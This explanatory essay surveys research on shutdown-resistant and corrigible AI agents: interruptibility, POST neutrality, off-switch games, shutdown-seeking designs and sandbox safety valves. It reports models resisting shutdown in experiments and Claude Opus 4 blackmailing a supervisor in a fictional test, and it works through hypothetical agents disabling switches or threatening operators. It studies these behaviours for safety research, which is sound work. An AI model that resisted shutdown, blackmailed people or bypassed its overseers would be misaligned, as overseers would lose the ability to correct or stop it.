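In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Armstrong looked instead at how an agent learns. People often have to stop a machine while it is learning by trial and error, and the machine can learn the wrong lesson from being stopped. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching earns a larger reward because it is more important, but when it rains, someone has to stop the robot and carry it indoors.

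Suppose fetching earns 10, sorting earns 6, and it rains half the time. Because the robot's owners interrupt its trips outside when it rains, those trips earn only 5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. Its owners meant to protect it from the rain, but they have taught it to avoid the place where they interrupt it. A more capable robot might learn to avoid the people who interrupt it.

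Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a period in which people override the agent's choice of action. They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to behave as it would have learned to behave without any interruptions. Whether it does so depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep an estimate of how valuable each action is in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

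Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward now + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose that γ is close to 1 and the robot earns nothing for the step of going outside. Q-learning estimates the value of going outside from the best action available there, which is fetching, so its estimate is about 10 however often it rains. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, which half the time is a forced stop worth nothing, so its estimate settles at about 5. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by having Sarsa use the action the agent would have chosen if nobody had interrupted it.

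These results hold in the limit of unlimited experience, and only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. If people stopped the robot every time it went outside, it would never learn what fetching is worth, so they have to let some trips continue.

Thornley and colleagues point out that the guarantee also does not extend to policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's choices directly in proportion to the rewards that follow. Developers commonly train language models with methods of this kind.

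Jan Leike and colleagues showed the difference in a 2017 experiment. In a small grid, an agent's shortest route to its goal crossed a square where it was interrupted half the time, and a button off the route disabled the interruptions. An agent called Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, took the short route despite the interruptions. An agent trained with A2C, which uses policy gradients, learned to press the button.

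Safe interruptibility is mainly about training. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that how to treat interventions matters while an agent is learning, but not once its policy is fixed. An agent that was never rewarded in training for avoiding shutdown might still resist it in a situation unlike any it was trained on, much as the CoinRun agent ran past the coin.

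### Preferences only between runs of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving agents Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, from start to shutdown. A POST agent may prefer one 50-step run to another, or one 100-step run to another, but it has no preference between any 50-step run and any 100-step run, however good or bad either is.

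An agent counts as preferring A to B if it reliably chooses A, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Utility indifference gives stopping and continuing exactly equal value, so a small improvement to either one makes the agent prefer it unless the correction changes too. A lack of preference can survive such an improvement. Thornley gives the example of someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. They always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint, but they still choose at random between mint with chips and pistachio. No set of scores can represent these choices, because pistachio would have to score the same as both kinds of mint, while mint with chips scored higher than plain mint.

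Preferences with such gaps are called incomplete. The theorems of Thornley and of Soares and colleagues suggest that useful agents will rarely lack a preference about shutdown, but they assume that preferences are complete. POST drops that assumption, so the theorems do not apply to it.

One worry is that people could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. Someone holding mint ice cream with chips might swap it for pistachio, and then swap the pistachio for plain mint, ending up with something worse. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, refusing the second swap because of what it held before. Some philosophers call it irrational to let past options affect a choice, but designers only need it to be possible.

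### Why the agent would not toss a coin over its off switch

Thornley argues that choosing at random between short and long runs would not lead an agent to resist shutdown half the time, because a capable agent outside a simple test never chooses between runs whose length is certain. Whatever it does, it might stop early or late, and resisting shutdown only changes the chances of each.

Thornley compares this to an ice-cream shop where a spinning wheel decides which flavour a customer gets. For a dollar, the seller will make one flavour more likely. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't pay. Similarly, he argues, a capable agent with no preference about how long it runs won't give anything up to make one length of run more likely. He calls this property neutrality.

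In the earlier example, the agent has a 100-step job, might be shut down at step 50, and needs 5 steps to disable the switch. Suppose that even if it disables the switch, there is still a tiny chance it will be stopped at step 50.

| Choice | Score if it runs for 50 steps | Score if it runs for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 50 | 100 |
| Disable the switch | 45 | 95 |

An ordinary agent again disables the switch, because this makes the longer run much more likely. A neutral agent compares the choices separately for each length of run. Disabling the switch would lower its score by 5 points whether the run is short or long, so it leaves the switch alone. It would do this even if its work were useless or harmful, which is why Thornley offers POST as a "third line of defence", in case developers fail both to make an agent want what people want and to make it dislike resisting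 shutdown.

The argument depends on resistance to shutdown always taking some time, energy or computing power. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, but he discusses exceptions. For example, an agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. It would not be trying to prevent shutdown, and people could guard against such accidents by having several ways to shut the agent down.

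A harder case is an agent that would take a successful escape as a sign of its own power. Suppose it expects to make 10 paperclips if it resists shutdown and survives, but only 3 if it doesn't resist and people happen to leave it running. If people stop it early, it expects to make none after resisting and 1 after not resisting. Resisting is now better if the agent keeps running and worse if it is stopped early, so neutrality doesn't rule it out.

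Thornley replies that surviving without resisting would also be good news for the agent, because it would suggest that people were willing to let it work. He adds that surviving after weak resistance would be stronger evidence of power than surviving after strong resistance, so the agent would put little effort into resisting. Both replies are plausible, but they are predictions about how capable agents would reason and do not follow from POST.

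POST also leaves some of the 2015 criteria unmet. Repairing a broken shutdown button takes effort and makes early shutdown more likely, so a neutral agent would not do it. Thornley says he is concerned with shutdown and not with the rest of corrigibility. On successors, he argues that an agent can most easily create helpers by copying itself, and that exact copies would also be neutral. But a reply published with the June 2026 version of *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that POST alone does not guarantee that an agent won't create other agents that resist shutdown. It adds that people would probably notice such attempts, because a neutral agent would not spend effort hiding them.

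### A reward for varying the length

To train a POST agent, developers need it to choose at random between different lengths of run and to do well whichever length it chooses. Thornley and colleagues designed a reward for this called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent plays many rounds in the same environment, with no memory of earlier rounds, and earns less for lengths that it has chosen often. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

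λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. λ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the reward for repeating a length falls.

Suppose that λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in all of its first ten rounds. In the eleventh round, a perfect long run earns 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and a perfect short run earns 0.9⁻⁵, or about 1.69. The agent would earn more by switching, but it can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best strategy is to choose at random. Over 32 rounds, an agent that always chose the long run and played it perfectly would earn about 15.9, while one that chose by tossing a fair coin and played both lengths perfectly would average about 32.7.

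Thornley and colleagues prove that any agent earning the highest expected reward in a series of two or more rounds must have the maximum neutrality and usefulness, as they define them. They measure neutrality by Shannon entropy, a standard measure of randomness:

neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

P(l) is the chance that the agent chooses length l, and Σ sums over all lengths. With two lengths, a 50/50 split gives 1 bit, a 90/10 split gives about 0.47, and always choosing the same length gives 0.

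Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects out of those it could collect in a run of the length it has chosen. If an agent chooses short and long runs equally often, and collects all the coins it could in short runs and two-thirds of them in long runs, its usefulness is about 0.83.

### Tests in small grids

Thornley and colleagues tested the DReST reward on very simple agents that looked up their choices in a table. In the main experiment, an agent moved around a grid containing coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A round lasted four moves, or eight if the agent pressed a button that delayed shutdown. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 131,072 rounds.

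The ordinary agents learned to press the button almost every time and take the 3-point coin. Their average neutrality was 0.20 and their usefulness 0.94. The DReST agents pressed the button about half the time, taking the 3-point coin when they did and the 2-point coin when they didn't. They scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, and learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

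The formula divides by m, the most an agent could collect, but nobody will know m exactly for a complicated job. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out m in another grid, where one coin was worth 1 and the other was worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, which corresponds to a split of about 89 to 11, as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. The reward therefore tolerates rough estimates of m, but not very inaccurate ones. They argue that even a lopsided split may be enough, since someone willing to let a biased coin toss decide has little reason to give anything up to bias it further.

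These agents were tested in the same grids they had trained in. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to new grids in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, none of them a rotated, reflected or shifted version of a training grid. They used two learning methods, PPO and A2C. The agent that learned to disable interruptions in 2017 was trained with A2C.

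| Method and reward | Usefulness in new grids | Neutrality in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The DReST agents remained fairly neutral in grids they had never seen. They also collected a larger share of the available coins there than the ordinary agents did, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The likely explanation is that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising the training grids, since the ordinary agents did better in those. The DReST agents' usefulness of 0.74 still means they missed about a quarter of the coins within reach.

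### Tests with language models

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, on 400 written versions of the coin problem. A typical question offered a coin worth 2 without pressing the delay button, a coin worth 4 after pressing it, and three worse options. On 1,000 new questions, a model trained with an ordinary reward always pressed the button and took the larger coin. The DReST model pressed the button and took the larger coin 436 times, took the smaller coin without pressing 564 times, and never chose a worse option.

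This shows that a language model can learn to choose at random between two run lengths. The theory also predicts that such a model won't influence its shutdown if doing so lowers the reward for each run length. Cullen and colleagues tested this with 100 questions in which influencing a human overseer lowered the reward for each length but raised the expected reward. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time, and the DReST model 47 per cent. The drop is large, but a model that had merely learned to answer at random would score about the same as the DReST model.

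The June 2026 version of *Towards shutdownable agents* describes a better test with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The test measured the probability that each model would give something up for a later shutdown, on 500 questions of a kind not seen in training. DReST training lowered the average probability from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. Added randomness would move the averages towards 50 per cent, so it can't explain why both ended well below that or why Llama's fell from a starting point already below it.

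Further questions tested whether the models had learned the right rule. A neutral model should influence shutdown when doing so improves the score for each length. Qwen favoured doing so, but Llama still tended not to, which suggests it had partly learned to avoid anything to do with shutdown.

A neutral agent should never give something up to delay its shutdown, but these models still assigned that option a probability of between a fifth and a third. It was the most likely choice on fewer than 1 per cent of questions, so a model that always took its most likely option would almost never choose it. But a model that picked options according to their probabilities would choose it about a quarter of the time, and an agent that runs for weeks might have many chances to do so. The models also chose from short lists of options. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that use computers, which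 would show whether the effect holds when a model has to work out for itself that it could resist.

### Thorstad's objection about lost work

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much useful work. In the coin problem, an ordinary agent always presses the delay button and collects 4 points, while a perfectly neutral one presses it half the time and averages 3. If the larger coin were worth 400, the ordinary agent would collect 400 and the neutral one would average 201, yet both would still score 1 for usefulness. The loss has no upper limit, because a neutral agent keeps choosing at random no matter how valuable the longer run becomes.

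He compares the agent to someone who reasons that they should not pay their taxes because, whether or not they are jailed for tax evasion, they will be better off having kept the money. This person mistakenly ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly ignores its own influence on how long it runs.

Thornley had already considered a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Paying makes sense because the owner would rather lose $10 than the windscreen. A POST agent doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. But this doesn't answer Thorstad's complaint, because the people who rely on the agent may well prefer the longer run.

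Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins collected would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. They chose their own measure because an agent could do well on total coins only by reliably preferring longer runs, and such an agent might resist shutdown.

Thornley's fuller answer is that the agent chooses at random in training, where it can fix the length of its run. In the real world, he argues, a POST agent would act as if it were certain that it could not affect its chance of being shut down at each moment. Under some further assumptions, it chooses the action whose values for each possible run length add up to the largest total, ignoring how likely each length is.

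Such an agent can still make long-term investments. In his example, it can either put $1 in its user's account now or invest the dollar and put in $3 later, if it is still running. The agent adds each option's value in a short run to its value in a long one. Taking the dollar is worth 1 in both, for a total of 2. Investing is worth nothing in a short run and 3 in a long one, for a total of 3, so the agent invests.

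By the same rule, the robot with the chemicals would choose the careful way, which totals 10.5 against −40 for the fast way. Unlike a utility-indifferent robot, a neutral one takes into account what happens if someone stops it. The drawback is that the agent would make the same investment whether an early shutdown was 1 per cent likely or 99 per cent likely. Designers can train the agent to give some lengths more weight than others, but the weights would not change when it learned that a shutdown was coming.

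Thornley's answer weakens Thorstad's objection but doesn't remove it. A neutral agent can plan ahead and work well for as long as it runs, but it won't give up anything to run longer. People who want a working switch have to accept some of the lost work. In the 100-step job, the neutral agent's expected score is 75 points instead of nearly 95, and the difference is exactly what an ordinary agent would gain by disabling the switch.

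Other losses would have no such benefit. A delivery robot that treated a flat battery as a shutdown would never make a detour to recharge. Its designers would have to teach it that only a deliberate decision to switch it off counts as shutdown, and that a flat battery means it managed the run badly. Cullen and colleagues have not yet measured how much ordinary work a neutral agent does when it doesn't know how long it will run.

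Thorstad doubts that making an agent neutral about being switched off is worth the loss of useful work before anyone has shown that agents would otherwise resist when it matters. If an agent would stop anyway when a person gave it a good reason, making it neutral would add little safety.

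## Designing an agent that has a reason to let itself be switched off

Thornley's neutral agents leave the off switch alone because they gain nothing by interfering with it. Other researchers want an agent that gains something when people stop it, and their designs fall into two families. In the first, the agent treats an order to stop as evidence that it was about to do something people would dislike, which is close to Thorstad's point that an agent's preferences can change when someone asks. In the second, shutdown is part of the agent's goal.

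### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, set out the first idea as a game between a robot and a person. Russell was one of the four authors. The robot is considering an action and has three choices:

- act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling the off switch
- switch itself off
- tell the person what it proposes, and wait while she either allows it or switches the robot off

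The robot's objective is to do whatever is good for the human, but it is unsure what that is. She knows whether the robot's proposed action would be good, though she couldn't write her preferences down as a formula. If the robot is switched off, the outcome has a value of zero.

Take an action that is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the robot acts at once, it expects

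0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If it waits for a person who never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. The robot then expects

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

So the robot waits. Disabling the switch would cost it 6 points, which is exactly the harm it expects her to prevent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than the best alternative, whatever the robot believes about the action. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

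The proof depends on the robot treating a press of the switch as evidence of what the person wants. If it expected the person to press the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth half a point and it would rather act. Utility indifference, by contrast, gives an agent no reason to want the switch to work.

### People who make mistakes

A robot also has to allow for bad decisions by the person who can switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

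Let e be the chance that the person decides wrongly, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This stays above 1, the value of acting at once, until e exceeds 6/13, or about 46 per cent. A robot this unsure should listen to anyone whose judgement is a little better than chance. This limit on e falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

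| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

The person's judgement is the same in every row, but a more confident robot expects her to prevent less harm, and she can still block a good action by mistake. The robot therefore has less reason to let her switch it off. This is partly what people would want, since a good driver shouldn't take orders from a toddler. Unfortunately, a robot that is confident and wrong would make the same calculation.

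Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed for any pattern of human mistakes and any robot beliefs. They found that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case.

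The kind of mistake the supervisor makes therefore matters. A nervous supervisor might never allow a bad action but block half of the good ones. The robot that is 70 per cent sure still waits for her, because waiting is worth 3.5 points. The robot that is 95 per cent sure bypasses her, because waiting is worth 4.75 points and acting is worth 8.5. It would bypass any supervisor who blocked more than about one good action in ten. Organisations often tell supervisors to stop a machine if in doubt, but by this calculation, supervisors who follow that advice give a confident robot a reason to ignore them.

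Wängberg and colleagues add that people may decide badly because they can't process information fast enough, for example when trades happen within milliseconds. In the off-switch game, the human slowness that worried Wiener also gives the machine a reason not to wait for people.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty and found that the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

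### A robot that has finished learning

A robot that studied someone for long enough might learn everything it could about her preferences. It would then learn nothing new from her decision to press the switch, so it would have no reason to wait for that decision. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

The robot might disable the switch even before it had finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide whether to act. In the first example, waiting for someone who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 5.7 points. Reading her emails instead would be worth 6.35 points if the robot then erred only 5 per cent of the time, so it would disable the switch and read them.

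Russell and his co-authors offer two replies. The first is that confidence alone doesn't remove the robot's reason to wait. With a person who never makes mistakes, a robot that is 99 per cent sure still does better by waiting, but it gains only 0.2 points, and real people make mistakes.

Their second reply addresses the suggestion that a robot which knew exactly what people wanted wouldn't need an off switch. They point out that it might still lack some crucial fact about the world. For example, a cleaning robot might know that its owner wants a spotless kitchen but not that two of her cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. This is a good reason to keep the switch, and also a reason for the robot to wait, provided it realises she may know something it doesn't.

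Russell treats deference as only part of AI safety, but in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* he calls the off-switch problem "really the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems" (quoted in Neth 2025, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*). He reasons that if people can switch a machine off, they may be able to control it in other ways too.

A robot may never learn everything about someone's preferences from watching her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that even a perfectly rational person's action can leave an assistant unsure of her goal, if that action suits another goal too. Suppose someone who wants tea always reaches for the kettle, while someone who wants any hot drink reaches for the kettle or the coffee machine equally often. An assistant that considers the two goals equally likely should be two-thirds sure that she wants tea after seeing her reach for the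 kettle.

This remaining doubt might keep the assistant willing to ask. But if it had started only 20 per cent sure that she wanted tea, it would now be one-third sure and would still think coffee was probably fine. She would have failed to correct it, even though she acted sensibly.

### When the person sees less than the robot

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. Russell was a co-author of this paper too. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the assistant knows which kind of code it has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

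| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she allows it. This plan averages 1 point over all four cases.

The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, since the worst result is a loss of 1 point, and waits only when the code is modern. This raises their average score to 1.75. Under the best plan for both, the assistant therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational.

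If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always wait, and the average would be 2 points. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. Partial communication is less reliable, and in some cases they construct, allowing the assistant one more possible message changes it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

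Giving the person more information can also make the assistant wait for her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if she sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, it runs one kind of code without asking, because her extra knowledge makes a better division of work possible.

The assistant can always defer to the person if she knows everything it knows, and it never needs to if it knows everything she knows. A very capable system, with more sensors and faster computation, would be closer to the second extreme, and the off switch matters most for such systems. This weakens the reply that people may know something the robot doesn't.

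Garber and colleagues argue that there is still reason to worry about an assistant that bypasses a person only when this gives her a better result, because a payoff table may leave out some of what people care about. The computer's owner might gladly give up 0.75 points to have the final say over her own files.

Their model also assumes that asking has no drawback. If each question took up 2 points' worth of a faultless person's time, the robot in the first example would still ask when it was 70 per cent sure but not when it was 95 per cent sure. Garber and colleagues leave open how often cases like theirs arise in real life.

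### When the objective itself is wrong

The off-switch game assumes that the robot correctly understands what it is trying to learn. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens if the programmers make a mistake. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has put a plus sign instead of a minus, in which case the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54.

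A robot with this error prefers the risky action whatever the person wants, so nothing it learns about her preferences can change its choice. The error coincides with the harmful case 5 per cent of the time and loses 50 points each time it does. That is an average loss of 2.5 points, which is more than the robot can ever gain. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot understands the order to stop but carries on.

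Programmers do make such errors. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI reported that a bug had reversed the sign of the reward used to train a language model. They were asleep during the training and woke to find that the model had learned to write the kind of text people rated worst.

Carey then considers a switch that the robot can't refuse. The person asks for the safe action and stops the robot if it starts on the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9 points. But if the faulty robot can find a way to avoid the switch, it does, and the losses return.

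Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small piece of software that engineers can check thoroughly. This software should still work if the robot's account of human preferences is badly wrong, and the rest of the system should have no reason to remove it. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

I find no answer to this in the replies above, because they concern a robot whose objective is correct but incomplete.

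 People most need an off switch when the objective is wrong.

### Agents that would rather not ask

Neth questions whether a robot would value the person's answer even if the robot's objective were correct. The proof that the robot never expects to do worse by waiting for that answer resembles a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. Good showed that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse, provided the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

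Exact updating takes too much computation in large problems, so real systems will only approximate it. Neth argues that an agent aware of this may sometimes be right to refuse free information.

Designers might also want an agent to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. In the first example, an agent that cared only about the worst outcome would switch itself off rather than wait for someone who might err, because waiting could end in −20 and switching off always gives zero. The agent would be harmless but also useless. On a motorway, however, where a sudden stop could be worse than any manoeuvre, a car that reasoned this way would act without asking.

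The robot may also misunderstand the answer. Neth uses Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking it at once is worth 10 on average, and asking her first is worth 18. If Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

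Now let Rob mishear yes as no, or no as yes, with probability e. For the confident Rob, asking is worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 5 × e = 40.5 − 41e

Rob should therefore book without asking if it mishears more than about 1.2 per cent of answers. For the less confident Rob, the limit is about 31 per cent.

Neth shows that deference isn't guaranteed, but doesn't show that it would be rare. Engineers can also make misheard answers less likely by using a button, which is much harder to misunderstand than a spoken sentence.

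### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is their own shutdown. People would get useful work from such an agent by giving it access to the shutdown button only after it completed its tasks.

Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits for such agents. First, developers could potentially create them by reinforcement learning. Second, the agents would avoid some dangerous instrumental goals, since an agent whose goal is to be shut down has little reason to seek long-term survival. Third, the shutdown button would act as a tripwire, because an agent that became capable enough to reach it without permission would press it, revealing the dangerous ability and switching itself off.

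The obvious danger is that the agent provokes people into stopping it. Suppose it values shutdown at 100 points, discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each day it has to wait, and its operators will switch it off when it finishes a ten-day job. Finishing the job is worth about 35 points to it now. Threatening to wipe the company's files is worth more if that has at least a 39 per cent chance of getting it switched off the next day. The operators could remove this incentive by refusing to switch off an agent that misbehaves, but then they would have to leave it running.

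Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome the problem of manipulation. Any agent whose success depends on people has some reason to manipulate them, but this one at least stops when it succeeds. That limits how long the harm lasts but not how much harm the agent does before then. A more patient agent that trusted its operators to keep their promise would also have less reason to make threats.

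Choosing how large a reward to give for shutdown is hard. Carey considers giving his robot a large reward for shutting down. The faulty robot then stops when told to, but the working robot shuts down too, so neither is useful. If the reward is too small, other objectives outweigh it.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a similar problem in a simple simulation, where an agent earns rewards for its own work and for serving its supervisor's requests. It can disable the supervisor and work without interruption. With the simulation's settings, the agent does better by disabling her if the reward for serving a request is less than about 82 per cent of the reward for a step of its own work. The reward for accepting supervision therefore has to rise as the agent's other work becomes more valuable.

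### Safety valves

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) gives the agent two goals. The first is to shut itself down, and the second is to be helpful if it can't. The aim is for a weak agent to give up on the first goal and be helpful, while a dangerously capable one switches itself off.

To arrange this, Conitzer puts one sandbox inside another. The inner one is weak, so that any agent with worrying abilities could get out of it. A simple, reliable shutdown button sits just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as engineers can make it, to keep the agent from going any further.

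Each dangerous ability needs its own way out of the inner sandbox. If developers worry that the agent might gain unrestricted internet access, they can set up a public web page that triggers shutdown as soon as the agent visits it. If they worry that it might manipulate people, they can provide puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating a real person.

Unlike the off-switch game, this design doesn't rely on people noticing the danger in time or being willing to switch off a profitable system. Conitzer doubts they would always be willing.

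He sets out an informal proof that developers who used the method would never build a dangerous agent. It needs four assumptions:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, some lower set is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an agent between those two levels before they build anything more capable.
- That agent gets out and presses the button immediately.
- Developers then stop building more capable agents.

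Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and uses them mainly to show what could go wrong. The first requires developers to foresee every dangerous ability. The last may be the least realistic, because a company whose agent has switched itself off could strengthen the inner sandbox and start again. After several rounds, the inner sandbox might be so strong that a dangerous agent could no longer escape it and would have to look for another way to shut itself down.

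An agent whose goal is to stay off also has a reason to prevent people from turning it back on. It might destroy the computers that could run it or, as Conitzer suggests, create other powerful AI systems to make sure its shutdown succeeds. If it earns 1 point for each of the next 1,000 days that it is off, a 20 per cent chance of a restart tomorrow lowers its expected total by about 200 points. An agent that instead earns a single reward when its current run ends loses nothing if someone restarts it later.

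An agent whose only goal is to press the button might disconnect it and keep pressing it forever. An agent whose only goal is to be off might choose a destructive way to shut down. Conitzer suggests wording the goal so that the agent aims to shut down by pressing the button.

A safety valve that works too late could also be harmful. People might depend on an agent for years before it discovered a way out and switched itself off. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an agent solves either at once or never. He also thinks designers could ensure that the agent soon finds it better to work than to keep looking for a way out.

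### Training either design into a language model

There is no proven way to build either design into a language model. Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents follow rules such as maximising expected utility, but notes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. Training a model on people's ratings also doesn't require it to track how far those ratings might differ from what people really want.

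Developers could imitate the off-switch game by training a model with simulated users whose preferences it can't see. The model could act, ask or stop, and its reward would depend on those preferences. It would probably learn to ask when it was unsure, which would be useful. But it would learn how reliable the simulated users were, and real users might make more mistakes or different ones. Training would also reward the model for asking less as it got better at guessing what users wanted. An error in how the simulation scored the model's actions would bring back Carey's problem.

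A prompt can tell a language model that its first goal is to shut down, but the prompt is only one influence on what the model does. Conitzer points out that a model trained to complete every objective might delay shutting down until it had finished its second objective, and make major changes in the world to do so. Reinforcement learning could strengthen the first goal by rewarding the model for reaching the shutdown button. Further training to be helpful might then weaken that goal, since a model that shuts down at the first opportunity is a poor assistant.

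Developers would also have to decide what counts as shutdown for a model that runs in thousands of conversations at once. Ending one conversation is easy to reward in training but leaves all the others running. If the model's goal were to stop every copy, a copy in one conversation would have a reason to interfere with the rest.

Part of Conitzer's design would work without changing the model's goals. Developers could set up the web page that triggers shutdown and connect it to any agent they run. This would shut down an agent that opened the page by accident, but an agent that knew what the page did and was trying to keep working would avoid it.

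## Whether current AI models stop when they are told to

Developers used examples and ratings, rather than any of the designs described so far, to train today's language models to follow instructions. Thorstad predicts that the models' respect for people's requests will usually outweigh any reason to carry on. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by giving models a task and then telling them to stop. Most models stop most of the time, but how often they stop varies greatly with the model, the wording of the request and whether the model can tell who sent it.

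### An unfinished set of maths problems

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that Thorstad examines most closely. They asked 13 models to work through a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down before it could finish the list. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and then answered more problems.

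The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when it was also told to shut down even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when it was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

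Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that the models were confused about what people wanted. They told three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, that shutdown took priority and how to allow it. None resisted in at least 500 runs each, even when told that a newer model would replace them. The models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate with that wording could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. The reply did not cover Grok 4, the model that resisted most stubbornly.

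The reply is good evidence that these models were not pursuing survival for its own sake, but weaker evidence that there was nothing to worry about. The agent with the 100-step job, too, disabled its off switch only because it had work left to do. Clearer instructions solved the problem here because someone had foreseen the conflict between finishing the maths and shutting down, but people who give an agent a month's work will not foresee every such conflict.

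### Models that face replacement

In a test described in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 read a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. The model usually blackmailed the supervisor to prevent the shutdown, and did so in 96 per cent of runs in one version of the test. Models from other developers also used blackmail. Most models still did so when they had no assigned goal and the emails said that their replacement would have the same priorities, so the need to finish an assigned task cannot fully explain the blackmail.

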